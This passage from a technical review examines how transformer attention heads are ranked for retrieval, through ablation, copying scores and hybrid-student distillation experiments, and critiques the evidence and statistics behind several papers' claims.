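A transformer student that keeps all its heads and goes through the same training would be a fairer ceiling than the untouched teacher, because its score would include any gain or loss from the training. Bick and colleagues trained such a student to check that the larger teacher had not introduced new abilities. Their hybrids with more attention also give a rough idea of how well a student can score after this training. The best student with 128 attention heads at fixed layers scored 57.2 on LAMBADA, 43.7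 on MMLU, 36.2 on GSM8K and 75.6 on SWDE. The ten-head version keeps 94.9% of that student's total score.

### How finely the dictionary can rank heads

The choice of ten heads depends on differences in the teacher's ablation scores, most of which are small. Removing the top head, L9H25, leaves 6.1% accuracy on the dictionary, and removing the second, L4H4, leaves 9.2%. Removing the 10th leaves 15.0%, the 20th 16.8%, and the 40th 18.1%.

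If the ranking used 1,000 samples per head, as in 2025, an accuracy of 15.0% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. For two heads tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between ranks 10 and 20 is about 1.6 points. The observed difference is 1.8 points, which could easily be noise. Even ranks 10 and 40, which are 3.1 points apart, would differ by less than two standard errors.

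Testing every head on the same questions reduces the error, because a hard question is hard whichever head is missing. The error then depends on how many questions the model gets right without one head but wrong without the other. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.0 point, and with 50, to about 0.7. The gap between ranks 10 and 20 would then be 1.8 or 2.6 standard errors. That would be respectable evidence for two heads chosen in advance, but these were selected by ranking 512 noisy scores and taking the extremes. Rank 11 has 15.3%, so the last head to enter the ten-head student made the cutoff by three questions in a thousand.

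The locations of the heads also suggest that the signal fades after about rank 10. Layers 8 to 10 contain 96 of the 512 heads, or 19%. They hold six of the top ten, where chance would give about two, but five of the next thirty, which is close to the five or six expected by chance.

The intact teacher probably scored only about 20% on the version of the dictionary test used to rank heads, though it scores 99.3% on the version used as a benchmark. If the two versions were the same, removing any one of at least forty heads would lower the score by more than 80 points. A few heads might be that critical, but not forty. The scores also rise so slowly from rank 20 to rank 40 that they seem to be leveling off near 20%. Guessing among 20 values gives 5%.

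The missing space before the answer may be responsible. In 2025, Bick and colleagues also described a version of the test in which the model writes ten tokens and passes if the right value appears among them. The 99.3% may come from this easier version. In that case, the ranking measures which heads matter when a small model is mostly failing. L9H25 would have an importance score of roughly 14 points rather than 93, and heads around rank 40 would score perhaps one or two. The results on SWDE suggest that the ranking is still useful, but any such list should include the intact accuracy, because readers need it to turn the remaining accuracies into importance scores.

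### Which heads the finished student uses

Bick and colleagues repeated the ablation on a trained student with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent ones. Removing any one of 11 attention heads or 5 recurrent heads brought dictionary accuracy below 70%, the threshold for counting a head as critical. Retrieval in the student therefore depends mostly on the heads that the ranking selected, though nearly half of the selected heads were not critical.

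This ablation probably used the easier version of the test. Removing one attention head reduced accuracy to 0.1%, far below the 5% expected from guessing among 20 values, which makes sense if the model had to write the answer. The student and teacher can therefore be compared by the order of their heads, but not by their accuracies.

The student's table renumbers the retained heads within each layer, so a head can't always be matched to its original, but in some layers all the retained heads came from the same group of ranks. Those in layers 8 and 9 came from the teacher's top ten, and all four are critical in the student. Those in layers 1, 3, 6 and 11 came from ranks 11 to 20, and only one of the four is critical; ablating it leaves 68.9% accuracy. The teacher's division between the top ten and the next ten therefore gives some information about which heads are critical after the student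 is trained.

The finer order of the ranking does not carry over from the teacher to the student. L4H4 ranked second in the teacher, but removing either of the two heads retained in layer 4 leaves the student with about 80% accuracy, so neither is critical. L9H25 fell from first place to sixth among the student's attention heads. A recurrent head in the same layer now matters more than L9H25, because removing it leaves accuracy at just 1.6%. Training can move a function to a new component, even one that started with no role in retrieval.

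The recurrent part also does some of the lookup when all 20 heads are present. Shrinking its state size from 64 to 8 lowered dictionary accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, so the attention heads alone are evidently not enough even for the test used to select them. SWDE fell less, from 72.5 to 71.0 and then 69.0, which suggests that the recurrent heads specialize more in short lists than in web pages, or that the attention heads already handle web pages well enough.

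The paper's claim that the student is five to six times as memory-efficient as comparable hybrids is based on a calculation that assumes ten attention heads and a state of size 8, whereas the 94.9% coverage comes from a student with a state of size 64. With a state of size 8, coverage was 89.3% even with 20 heads. By the paper's formula, a hybrid that keeps a quarter of its attention layers needs about 2.5 times as much memory at 4,096 tokens as a ten-head student with the larger state, and 3.3 times as much as one with the smaller state. On inputs of 128 tokens, the larger state would cancel the saving.

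### Ten heads against whole layers

Testing whether the ranking helps requires comparing the ten heads with another choice of heads. Bick and colleagues compared them with students that keep all the heads in three or four evenly spaced layers. These students had coverage of 82% to 98%, including the dictionary. The table below shows coverage without the dictionary and how many of the teacher's top ten heads each layer pattern happens to contain.

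| Layers with full attention | Heads kept | Top-ten heads among them | Dictionary accuracy | Coverage without dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 128 | 2 | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 128 | 4 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 128 | 5 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| 4, 9, 14 | 96 | 2 | 99.0% | 93.6% |
| *None (top ten heads only)* | 10 | 10 | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 128 | 1 | 95.0% | 91.6% |
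| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 128 | 2 | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| 3, 8, 13 | 96 | 3 | 99.1% | 87.1% |
| 2, 7, 12 | 96 | 1 | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| 1, 6, 11 | 96 | 0 | 97.6% | 74.7% |

The ten top-ranked heads beat five of the nine patterns, each of which keeps about ten times as many heads. This is the best evidence in the paper that the ranking finds useful heads. The pattern with none of the top ten also does worst by a wide margin.

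Beyond that, the number of top-ranked heads in a pattern predicts its performance poorly. The best pattern has only two of them and lacks both L9H25 and L4H4. Bick and colleagues attribute the good result for layers 4, 9 and 14 to those two heads, but layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 also include L9H25 and reach only 87.3%. The two best patterns both include layer 10, which contains the heads ranked third and ninth, so those heads may matter more on real tasks than their dictionary ranks imply, though nine patterns are too few to be sure.

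The bottom row also shows why a retrained student can't test necessity. Layers 1, 6 and 11 contain none of the top ten heads, yet their student scores 97.6% on the dictionary after training. In the intact teacher, removing L9H25 alone pushed accuracy on the ranking version of the test almost down to chance. One finished model can depend on a head that another has learned to work without. A student's success therefore doesn't show that other sets of heads would have failed, and several other sets in the table succeeded. Bick and colleagues nevertheless write that keeping the retrieval heads is "both necessary and sufficient" for closing the performance gap. Their comparison contradicts the claim of necessity if it refers to the top ten heads.

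The student in the same row gets a near-perfect score on dictionary lookup but only 50.9 on SWDE and 18.5 on GSM8K, well below the ten-head student's 71.1 and 34.4. Once a student has been trained, the dictionary test is too easy to reveal differences that matter on real text.

Bick and colleagues also tested students that lose their attention layers in stages, but some of those results may be rounded or estimated. Two thirds of the benchmark scores for these students end in .0 or .5, compared with a quarter for the fixed patterns and about a fifth expected by chance.

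The paper doesn't test a student built around ten random heads, or ten heads from a different ranking. Random heads would probably do worse, given how poorly 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 performed, but we don't know how much worse. A ranking based on something other than dictionary lookups might do just as well as the one used. The missing control also affects a result on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Bick and colleagues added heads in order of rank and found that the first ten improved perplexity the most. The first ten heads in any order might do so, because going from no attention to a little could help more than any later addition. Adding the heads in random order would show how much of the improvement comes from the ranking.

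### Other rankings under the same training

Li and colleagues came closest to running the missing control, though they compared ways of choosing whole layers rather than heads. They converted Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B into hybrids and gave every student the same amount of training. One method bypassed each layer of the teacher in turn and ranked the layers by how much the score on a synthetic key-value test dropped. Another kept layers at even intervals.

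Li and colleagues' own method instead starts from a student with every layer converted to linear attention. They restore full attention in one layer, train the student briefly, and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far its predicted probabilities are from the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They repeat this for each layer and keep full attention in the layers where restoring it reduces the divergence most.

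The table gives scores on RULER, a set of mostly synthetic tests of long-context abilities, for students that keep a quarter of their attention layers:

| Basis for choosing layers | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.461 | 0.690 |
| Ablation on key-value recall | 0.590 | 0.639 |
| Restoration and KL divergence | 0.754 | 0.863 |

The key-value ranking did better than spacing the layers evenly in Llama. In Qwen it did worse, except when only an eighth of the layers were kept, where it scored 0.542 against 0.441. It was well behind the KL-based choice in every case. So a synthetic lookup ranking can be better than no ranking, particularly when few layers are kept, but it isn't reliably better.

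One likely reason is that ablation measures how much the teacher depends on a layer, while an engineer building a hybrid needs to know how much worse the replacement would be. A layer that collects words from the same line may be vital to the teacher but easy for a recurrent layer to imitate. A result from Li and colleagues fits this explanation. When they started from full attention and converted the layers whose loss seemed least harmful, the Llama student scored 0.495, compared with 0.754 when they started from an all-linear student and added attention layers back. For Qwen, the scores were closer, at 0.826 and 0.863.

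A ranking that scores components one at a time might also include two that do the same work, or miss both. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, try to avoid this by choosing all the layers together. Each layer has a full-attention branch and a linear-attention branch, mixed by a gate between 0 and 1. They train only the gates to preserve the model's behavior on synthetic texts with hidden passkeys, and penalize the use of full attention. The layers with the largest gate values keep full attention.

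Lan and colleagues tested the resulting students on SWDE and two other tasks that require finding information in real documents, with the same training for each selection method. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three-task average was 68.1, 67.7 or 70.2, depending on the type of linear attention, compared with 58.1, 60.7 and 62.1 for even spacing. A synthetic retrieval task can therefore guide choices that also work on real documents. But the synthetic text itself seems to have contributed modestly. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, training the gates on ordinary text gave RULER scores of 57.2 and 61.6 for two types of linear attention, and the passkey texts raised them to 59.0 and 64.7.

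The KL-based method also did less well in this comparison than Li and colleagues' own experiments would suggest. Its averages for Qwen3-1.7B were 54.5, 58.7 and 69.6, which were lower than those for even spacing with two of the three types of linear attention. The best choice of layers evidently depends on the replacement and the training as well as on the teacher, so no list of important heads could be right for every student.

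Bick and colleagues studied only models with fewer than three billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models may spread retrieval over more heads. They also note that the dictionary may miss heads needed for multi-hop retrieval, where the model must use one retrieved item to find another. Li and colleagues tried a multi-hop version of their key-value test, in which a key leads to the value through a chain of aliases. When used to choose a quarter of the layers, it raised the Qwen student's score from 0.639 to 0.716 but lowered the Llama student's from 0.590 to 0.551. Making the synthetic test harder in this way therefore doesn't reliably help, which is one reason to choose heads by their effect on several capabilities, as *HydraHead* (2026) does.

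## How the way a head is removed changes its rank

In 2025, Bick and colleagues ranked heads by setting each one's output to zero. Other researchers replace the output with something else, such as the head's average output, and this can change a head's rank. The ranking also depends on whether researchers remove heads one at a time or in groups, because the rest of the model may make up for a single missing head. On the evidence so far, removing heads only one at a time distorts rankings more than the choice of replacement does.

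### What goes in the head's place

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on an input $x$ into two parts:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a set of reference inputs, and $\delta_h(x)$ is the difference between its output on input $x$ and that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. Suppose a head's average output on dictionary prompts indicates that a number comes next, and the rest of its output specifies 58. Mean ablation then tests only whether the model needs this head to determine which number comes next.

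| Method | What replaces the output | What the drop in performance reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Loss of everything the head adds, plus any disruption caused by the zeros |
| Mean ablation | The head's average over reference inputs | Loss of whatever varies between those inputs |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on an unrelated input | Loss of the right information and the presence of irrelevant information |
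| Activation patching | The head's output on a matched input | The effect of whatever differs between the two inputs |
| Substitution | A different head's output | Loss of the head's own contribution and the presence of a foreign one |
| Uniform attention | An equal average over all positions so far | Loss of the head's choice of where to attend |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Zeros, with all attention weights fixed | Loss of what the head adds, without changes in where later heads attend |

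The result of mean ablation depends on the inputs used to compute the average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. An average over sentences like this would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, which helps with the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. For the same reason, an average over dictionary prompts probably preserves more of a retrieval head's contribution than an average over web pages would.

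Resample ablation gives the later layers an output that the head actually produces, but a test with a single replacement is noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) used outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied a lot from one to the next. In a lookup test, the replacement may also carry a value from the wrong dictionary, which could hurt performance more than having no value at all.

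The method names are not entirely consistent. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head attend equally to every position up to the current one and calls this mean ablation, although it averages over positions in one input rather than over many inputs.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses pattern-preserving ablation, which runs the model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights. The second run zeroes the chosen head and makes all the other heads use the recorded weights. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before, though the value vectors they read there can change.

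Pattern-preserving ablation can hide a head's importance. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found four heads that work by steering later heads' attention away from the repeated name. This ablation would make the four look much less important than they are, because the later heads would still attend to the right name.

### When zeros do damage of their own

If a head's output normally stays close to its average, later layers can come to depend on that average. Zeroing the head removes it and gives those layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their zero-ablation results were noisy. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, calls zeroing "a clear test of necessity". That description is fair if the question is whether the trained model can do without the head's output, but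 zeroing is a less clear test of whether the head carries information the task requires.

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on four-option questions about patterns of symbols. They zeroed increasing numbers of heads, starting with those a patching test had ranked highest. With 800 heads removed, about 16% of the total, accuracy was zero. If the model had only lost track of the pattern, it would still have scored about 25% by guessing, so it had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

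Zeroing can also make a head look less important than it is. Before the model converts the final residual stream into logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities), it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how this step hides part of a head's contribution. Suppose the right token has logit $L$, a head in the last layer contributes $d$ of it, and removing the head shrinks $S$ to $S'$. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

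$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

With $L = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda measured $S$ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. $S$ shrank on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resample ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had been adding to it.

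This final division multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which single-token answer scores highest. It affects importance scores based on logits or probabilities, but not those based on the accuracy of one-token answers. Similar divisions before earlier layers can affect both kinds of score.

Zeroing a head with a large output might also do more damage, whatever the head's function. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, checked for this in a layer of Gemma 4 31B that controlled a simulated robot through a small trained interface. L26H28 ranked fourth of the layer's 32 heads by damage when zeroed, and it stayed fourth after a correction for the size of each head's output projection.

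### Backup heads and self-repair

A more serious problem is that an important head can get a low score because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. In GPT-2 small, three heads that Wang and colleagues call *name movers* (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) do most of the copying of the right name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three together, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they labeled the eight with the most influence *backup name movers*. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

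Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. McGrath and colleagues then found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. For middle layers, changes later in the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers contributing more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer and did so less after the ablation.

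Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's *direct effect* on the correct token's logit, which is the part of its output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers, and the actual drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied too much between tokens for a fixed correction to recover their true importance. By a rough estimate, the shrinking of $S$ alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

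Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair often leaves the list of important heads unchanged. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest even if their scores are too low. Heads near a cutoff are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it, and those are the heads whose selection is in doubt for a ten-head student.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to lookup. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that *induction heads* did not seem to benefit from self-repair. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which is close to what a dictionary lookup requires. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence of compensation for retrieval heads. As the first ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one after another, backup heads contributed more and more. Copy-suppression heads, which make tokens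 that other heads are copying less likely, gradually lost almost all of their suppression by the tenth removal.

Once the suppression is gone, it can't fall any further to offset the damage from removing more heads, so later removals should do more harm. This could be why disabling the second ten heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score much more than disabling the first ten, though differences between the heads could also explain it.

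"Self-repair" may be a misleading name for some of these effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent response to an ablation comes from opposition already present in the intact model. If one head adds 1.0 to a logit and another subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

This general kind of opposition is common in current models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often supplied some of the missing contribution instead of opposing it. This effect was strongest in early layers. For someone making a ranking, the main consequence is that the drop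 in performance understates what the removed part was contributing.

### Removing heads one at a time or together

In a hypothetical model that answers 95% of lookups correctly, heads A and B can each do the lookup alone, and head C helps a little.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| A | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.65 |

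Removing one head at a time ranks C first. The scores of A and B are small enough to be sampling error and sum to only 0.02, but removing both heads together causes a drop of 0.65. An engineer who kept only the top-ranked head would remove both A and B, and the model could no longer do the lookup.

Cumulative ablation, which removes heads in ranked order without restoring any, would show that something in the list matters, but it could mislead about which head is responsible. Suppose removing A lowers performance by 0.01 and then removing B lowers it by another 0.64. If the order were reversed, the large drop would come when A was removed. A steep drop therefore doesn't show that the latest head is more important than those already removed. And if low scores place A and B far down the list, a test that stops after 30 heads may never reach them.

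Real models vary widely in how much they share a function between heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines what vision-language models do when a picture conflicts with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer that prior knowledge suggests. In 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, removing any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so a one-at-a-time ranking would work much better there. Even when the answer did not change, removing a single head lowered the promoted answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so scores based on logits can detect partial contributions that accuracy misses.

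One way to find backup heads is to remove the main heads first and then score the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary one-at-a-time scores, a randomly chosen backup head had a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen head from the rest of the model, where 50% is chance level. Scoring heads by how much their effect grew after the three name movers were removed raised this to 94%. The 60% figure puts the backups slightly above the middle of the ordinary ranking on average, although the paper describes them as near the bottom.

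That method requires knowing the main heads already. Removing random groups doesn't. For *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), researchers removed about 5% of a model's 1,152 heads at random, 200 times over, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the damage. The size of the groups affects how well this finds redundant heads. In the invented model, removing A costs 0.01 if B is present and 0.64 if B is absent. With random groups of 5%, B is absent about 5% of the time, so the average cost of removing A is

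$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.64 \approx 0.04$$

Removing heads in groups of 25%, the size Yang and colleagues used for video models, raises the average damage to about 0.17. Removing larger groups exposes redundancy better, but it also does more general damage, which makes each head's contribution harder to separate.

Heads can also depend on one another, and then single ablations count the same loss twice. In the shortened Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the gather head or the aggregate head reduced the model to guessing on MMLU, so removing both could hardly do more damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar overlap between larger sets. In four models, removing five induction heads and separately removing the rest of their group did well over as much total damage as removing the whole group at once. In such cases, a high single score is accurate evidence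 that a head is necessary, but keeping one head of a dependent pair without the other would be useless.

Cumulative tests need a random control at every step. Pinier and colleagues zeroed 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that tend to focus on whichever symbol appears only once. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads brought it below 50%. Without that control, the first drop might suggest that the chosen heads make a modest contribution. Across 17 models, removing heads chosen this way also did less damage on average than removing random ones. For very large sets, a control with no shared heads may not exist. One group in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contained 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads, and its layer-matched control had to include 222 of the same heads.

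Retraining can also change the result of a joint ablation. Bektursun trained small input and output layers around a fixed part of Gemma 4 31B to do associative recall on bit strings. In one version, zeroing L27H2 alone raised the error rate by 0.097. In a later test, zeroing L27H2 and three other highly ranked heads raised the error rate only from 0.05 to 0.07. Bektursun's explanation is that a retrained version can use different heads for the same matching task, even though the heads themselves haven't changed.

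### Different methods on the same heads

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing the five most important heads for GSM8K from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on that benchmark by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference could easily be noise. On arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. But heads with effects this large are the easiest case, so these results are only weak evidence that the two methods agree on heads in the middle of a ranking.

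In the same experiments, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K by 6.0% and MMLU by 0.2%. When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 heads in the same model, MMLU dropped by 30 points. The small effect of random removal on MMLU makes it less likely that disabling any 20 heads would cause such a drop, though 20 random heads could do more harm than five.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made a broader comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested whether models learning a task from ten examples in the prompt rely more on induction heads or on *function-vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Removing function-vector heads did more harm, whether Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs with means, zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head.

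The conclusion did depend on which heads were removed together. At first, removing the top induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, but some of those induction heads were function-vector heads as well. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. The conclusion also depended on the performance measure. On a test of how much better a model predicts text late in a passage than early on, induction heads were more important than function-vector heads in most of the larger models.

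Aoyama and Wilcox compared full ablation with pattern-preserving ablation in a study of how well language models predict human reading times. They zeroed heads one at a time and report that both methods gave similar results. This is limited support for treating the methods as interchangeable, because the main result was negative. Of 200 correlations between a head's attention behavior and the effect of removing it, none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Two methods could rank the heads quite differently and still both produce that result. In one of the five models, the two methods were identical because the model had only one attention layer, which left no later attention patterns to preserve.

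The choice of method did matter in *Thinking Sparks!*. In preliminary experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zero ablation for their main results. They take a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the group, as measured by switching it off completely. The zeros may have done extra damage, or the heads may have been doing something useful that stayed much the same across inputs, which mean ablation would have left in place.

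If the second explanation is right, zero and mean ablation should disagree most about heads that do the same thing on every input. A retrieval head's useful output changes with every new dictionary, so both methods should remove it and mostly agree on the top of a key-value ranking. Ranking the same heads both ways would test this and take only one more pass through the model's heads.

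## Ranking heads by copying in needle-in-a-haystack tests

Ranking heads by ablation requires a separate run of the test for each head, and the rest of the model may compensate for a missing head, which hides what that head did. Recording where each head attends while the intact model writes its answer takes less compute. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find what it named retrieval heads. The paper ranked heads by how often each one attended to the word the model was writing, and used ablation only afterwards, to check that the top-ranked heads mattered.

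### The copying score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert a short sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. One well-known needle is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A head *copies* a token if the model writes a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. For one test, the score of head $h$ is

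$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied. Suppose that the needle is just "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word:

| Model writes | Head attends most to | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | The first token of the prompt | No |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
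| in | "sandwich" in the needle | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |

The head copied four of the six tokens, so it scores 0.67. It gets no credit for "in", although it was attending to the right sentence.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero, so those heads are tied in each model's ranking.

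Scores for a base model and its further-trained versions correlated above 0.8. Correlations between model families were close to zero, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. However, heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained models, so the correlation could be near zero even if two families organized retrieval in the same way.

The score uses only the position of the largest attention weight, so a head that puts 30% of its attention on the right token and 31% on the first token of the prompt gets no credit. The score also ignores what the head adds to the residual stream. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) separates attention from output in vision-language models by ablating heads that attend to the right image, heads whose output carries recoverable information about it, and heads that do both. The heads that do both account for most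 of the damage.

The copying score only detects literal copying in a single step, so it would be low for some heads that matter for retrieval. On a multiple-choice question, the gather head and the aggregate head that Bick and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would both score zero. The gather head acts before the model outputs anything, and the aggregate head attends to a line break while the model outputs a letter. Both may behave differently on a needle test. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) offers a way to rank heads when the model doesn't copy the answer word for word.

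### Masking the top heads afterwards

To check the ranking, Wu and colleagues masked heads in a version of Llama 2 7B trained for long inputs and gave it new needles. The model scored 63.6 with the top 20 heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random non-retrieval heads masked. All three models they tested scored below 50 with 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads. As more heads were masked, the models first retrieved only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park, and then began to invent answers.

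That establishes necessity for the kind of test that produced the ranking. For transfer to other tasks, Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has 1,024 heads. They had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and they also ran GSM8K and MMLU with and without written-out reasoning. These are the scores in the version that Wu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025:

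| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1, word overlap with the right answer) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
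| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The news questions provide the clearest evidence of transfer. Random masking did almost no harm, so the gaps of 9.2 and 23.1 points between the two kinds of masking reflect which heads were masked. The text is natural, but the task is still to find a stated fact and repeat it.

On GSM8K, masking random heads did about half as much damage as masking retrieval heads. The score fell by 10.7 points rather than 23.0 with 50 heads masked, and by 23.8 rather than 43.1 with 100. This supports the suspicion that long written solutions are fragile, and much of the GSM8K drop in the dictionary experiment of 2025 could also have come from general damage. Masking retrieval heads still lowered the score by 12 to 19 points more than masking random ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the model missing facts in the question. In one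 of their examples, the masked model adds up the cost of shorts and pants but leaves out the shoes. The same answer also gives three times $16.50 as $59.10, so retrieval wasn't the only problem.

Without written-out reasoning, masking hardly changed the scores, and Wu and colleagues infer that the model was then relying on its internal knowledge. The GSM8K result can't support this, because a score of 2.5% has almost no room to fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about the same problem in GPT-2 small, which scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0.0% on the arithmetic task meant to show that the heads were specific to copying. With reasoning, the score on MuSiQue fell only from 11.4 to 9.3 and 9.9, although its questions require combining facts from several paragraphs and so should depend heavily on retrieval. That score was also low to begin with.

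MMLU in the answer-only format is the most puzzling row, because its score does have room to fall. Masking 100 retrieval heads lowered it by 3 points, no more than masking random heads did. When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 dictionary-ranked heads in Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell by 30 points. The gap may be due to differences in the models and prompts, or the copying score may miss the heads that fetch the answer letter. Masking both sets of heads in one model would show which explanation is right.

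"Masking" a head also means different things in different papers. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* zeroes each head's output and contrasts this with earlier retrieval-head work that masked the query. Masking the query disrupts where a head attends but still lets it add a mixture of values to the residual stream.

### Whether copying and ablation select the same heads

Wu and colleagues ablated heads only in groups, so they provide no ablation score for each head to compare with its copying score. Needle accuracy would be a poor basis for such scores anyway, because a test on which the intact model is perfect can't easily show which heads matter most. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied how retrieval heads depend on rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way of giving a model information about token order. OLMo-2-7B answered every needle question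 correctly, and zeroing 16 of the 128 dimensions in any one of its top 30 heads did not change its accuracy. Both OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B clearly needed their retrieval heads as a group, however. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing all 87 detected heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 random heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 0.58, and zeroing random heads again caused no loss.

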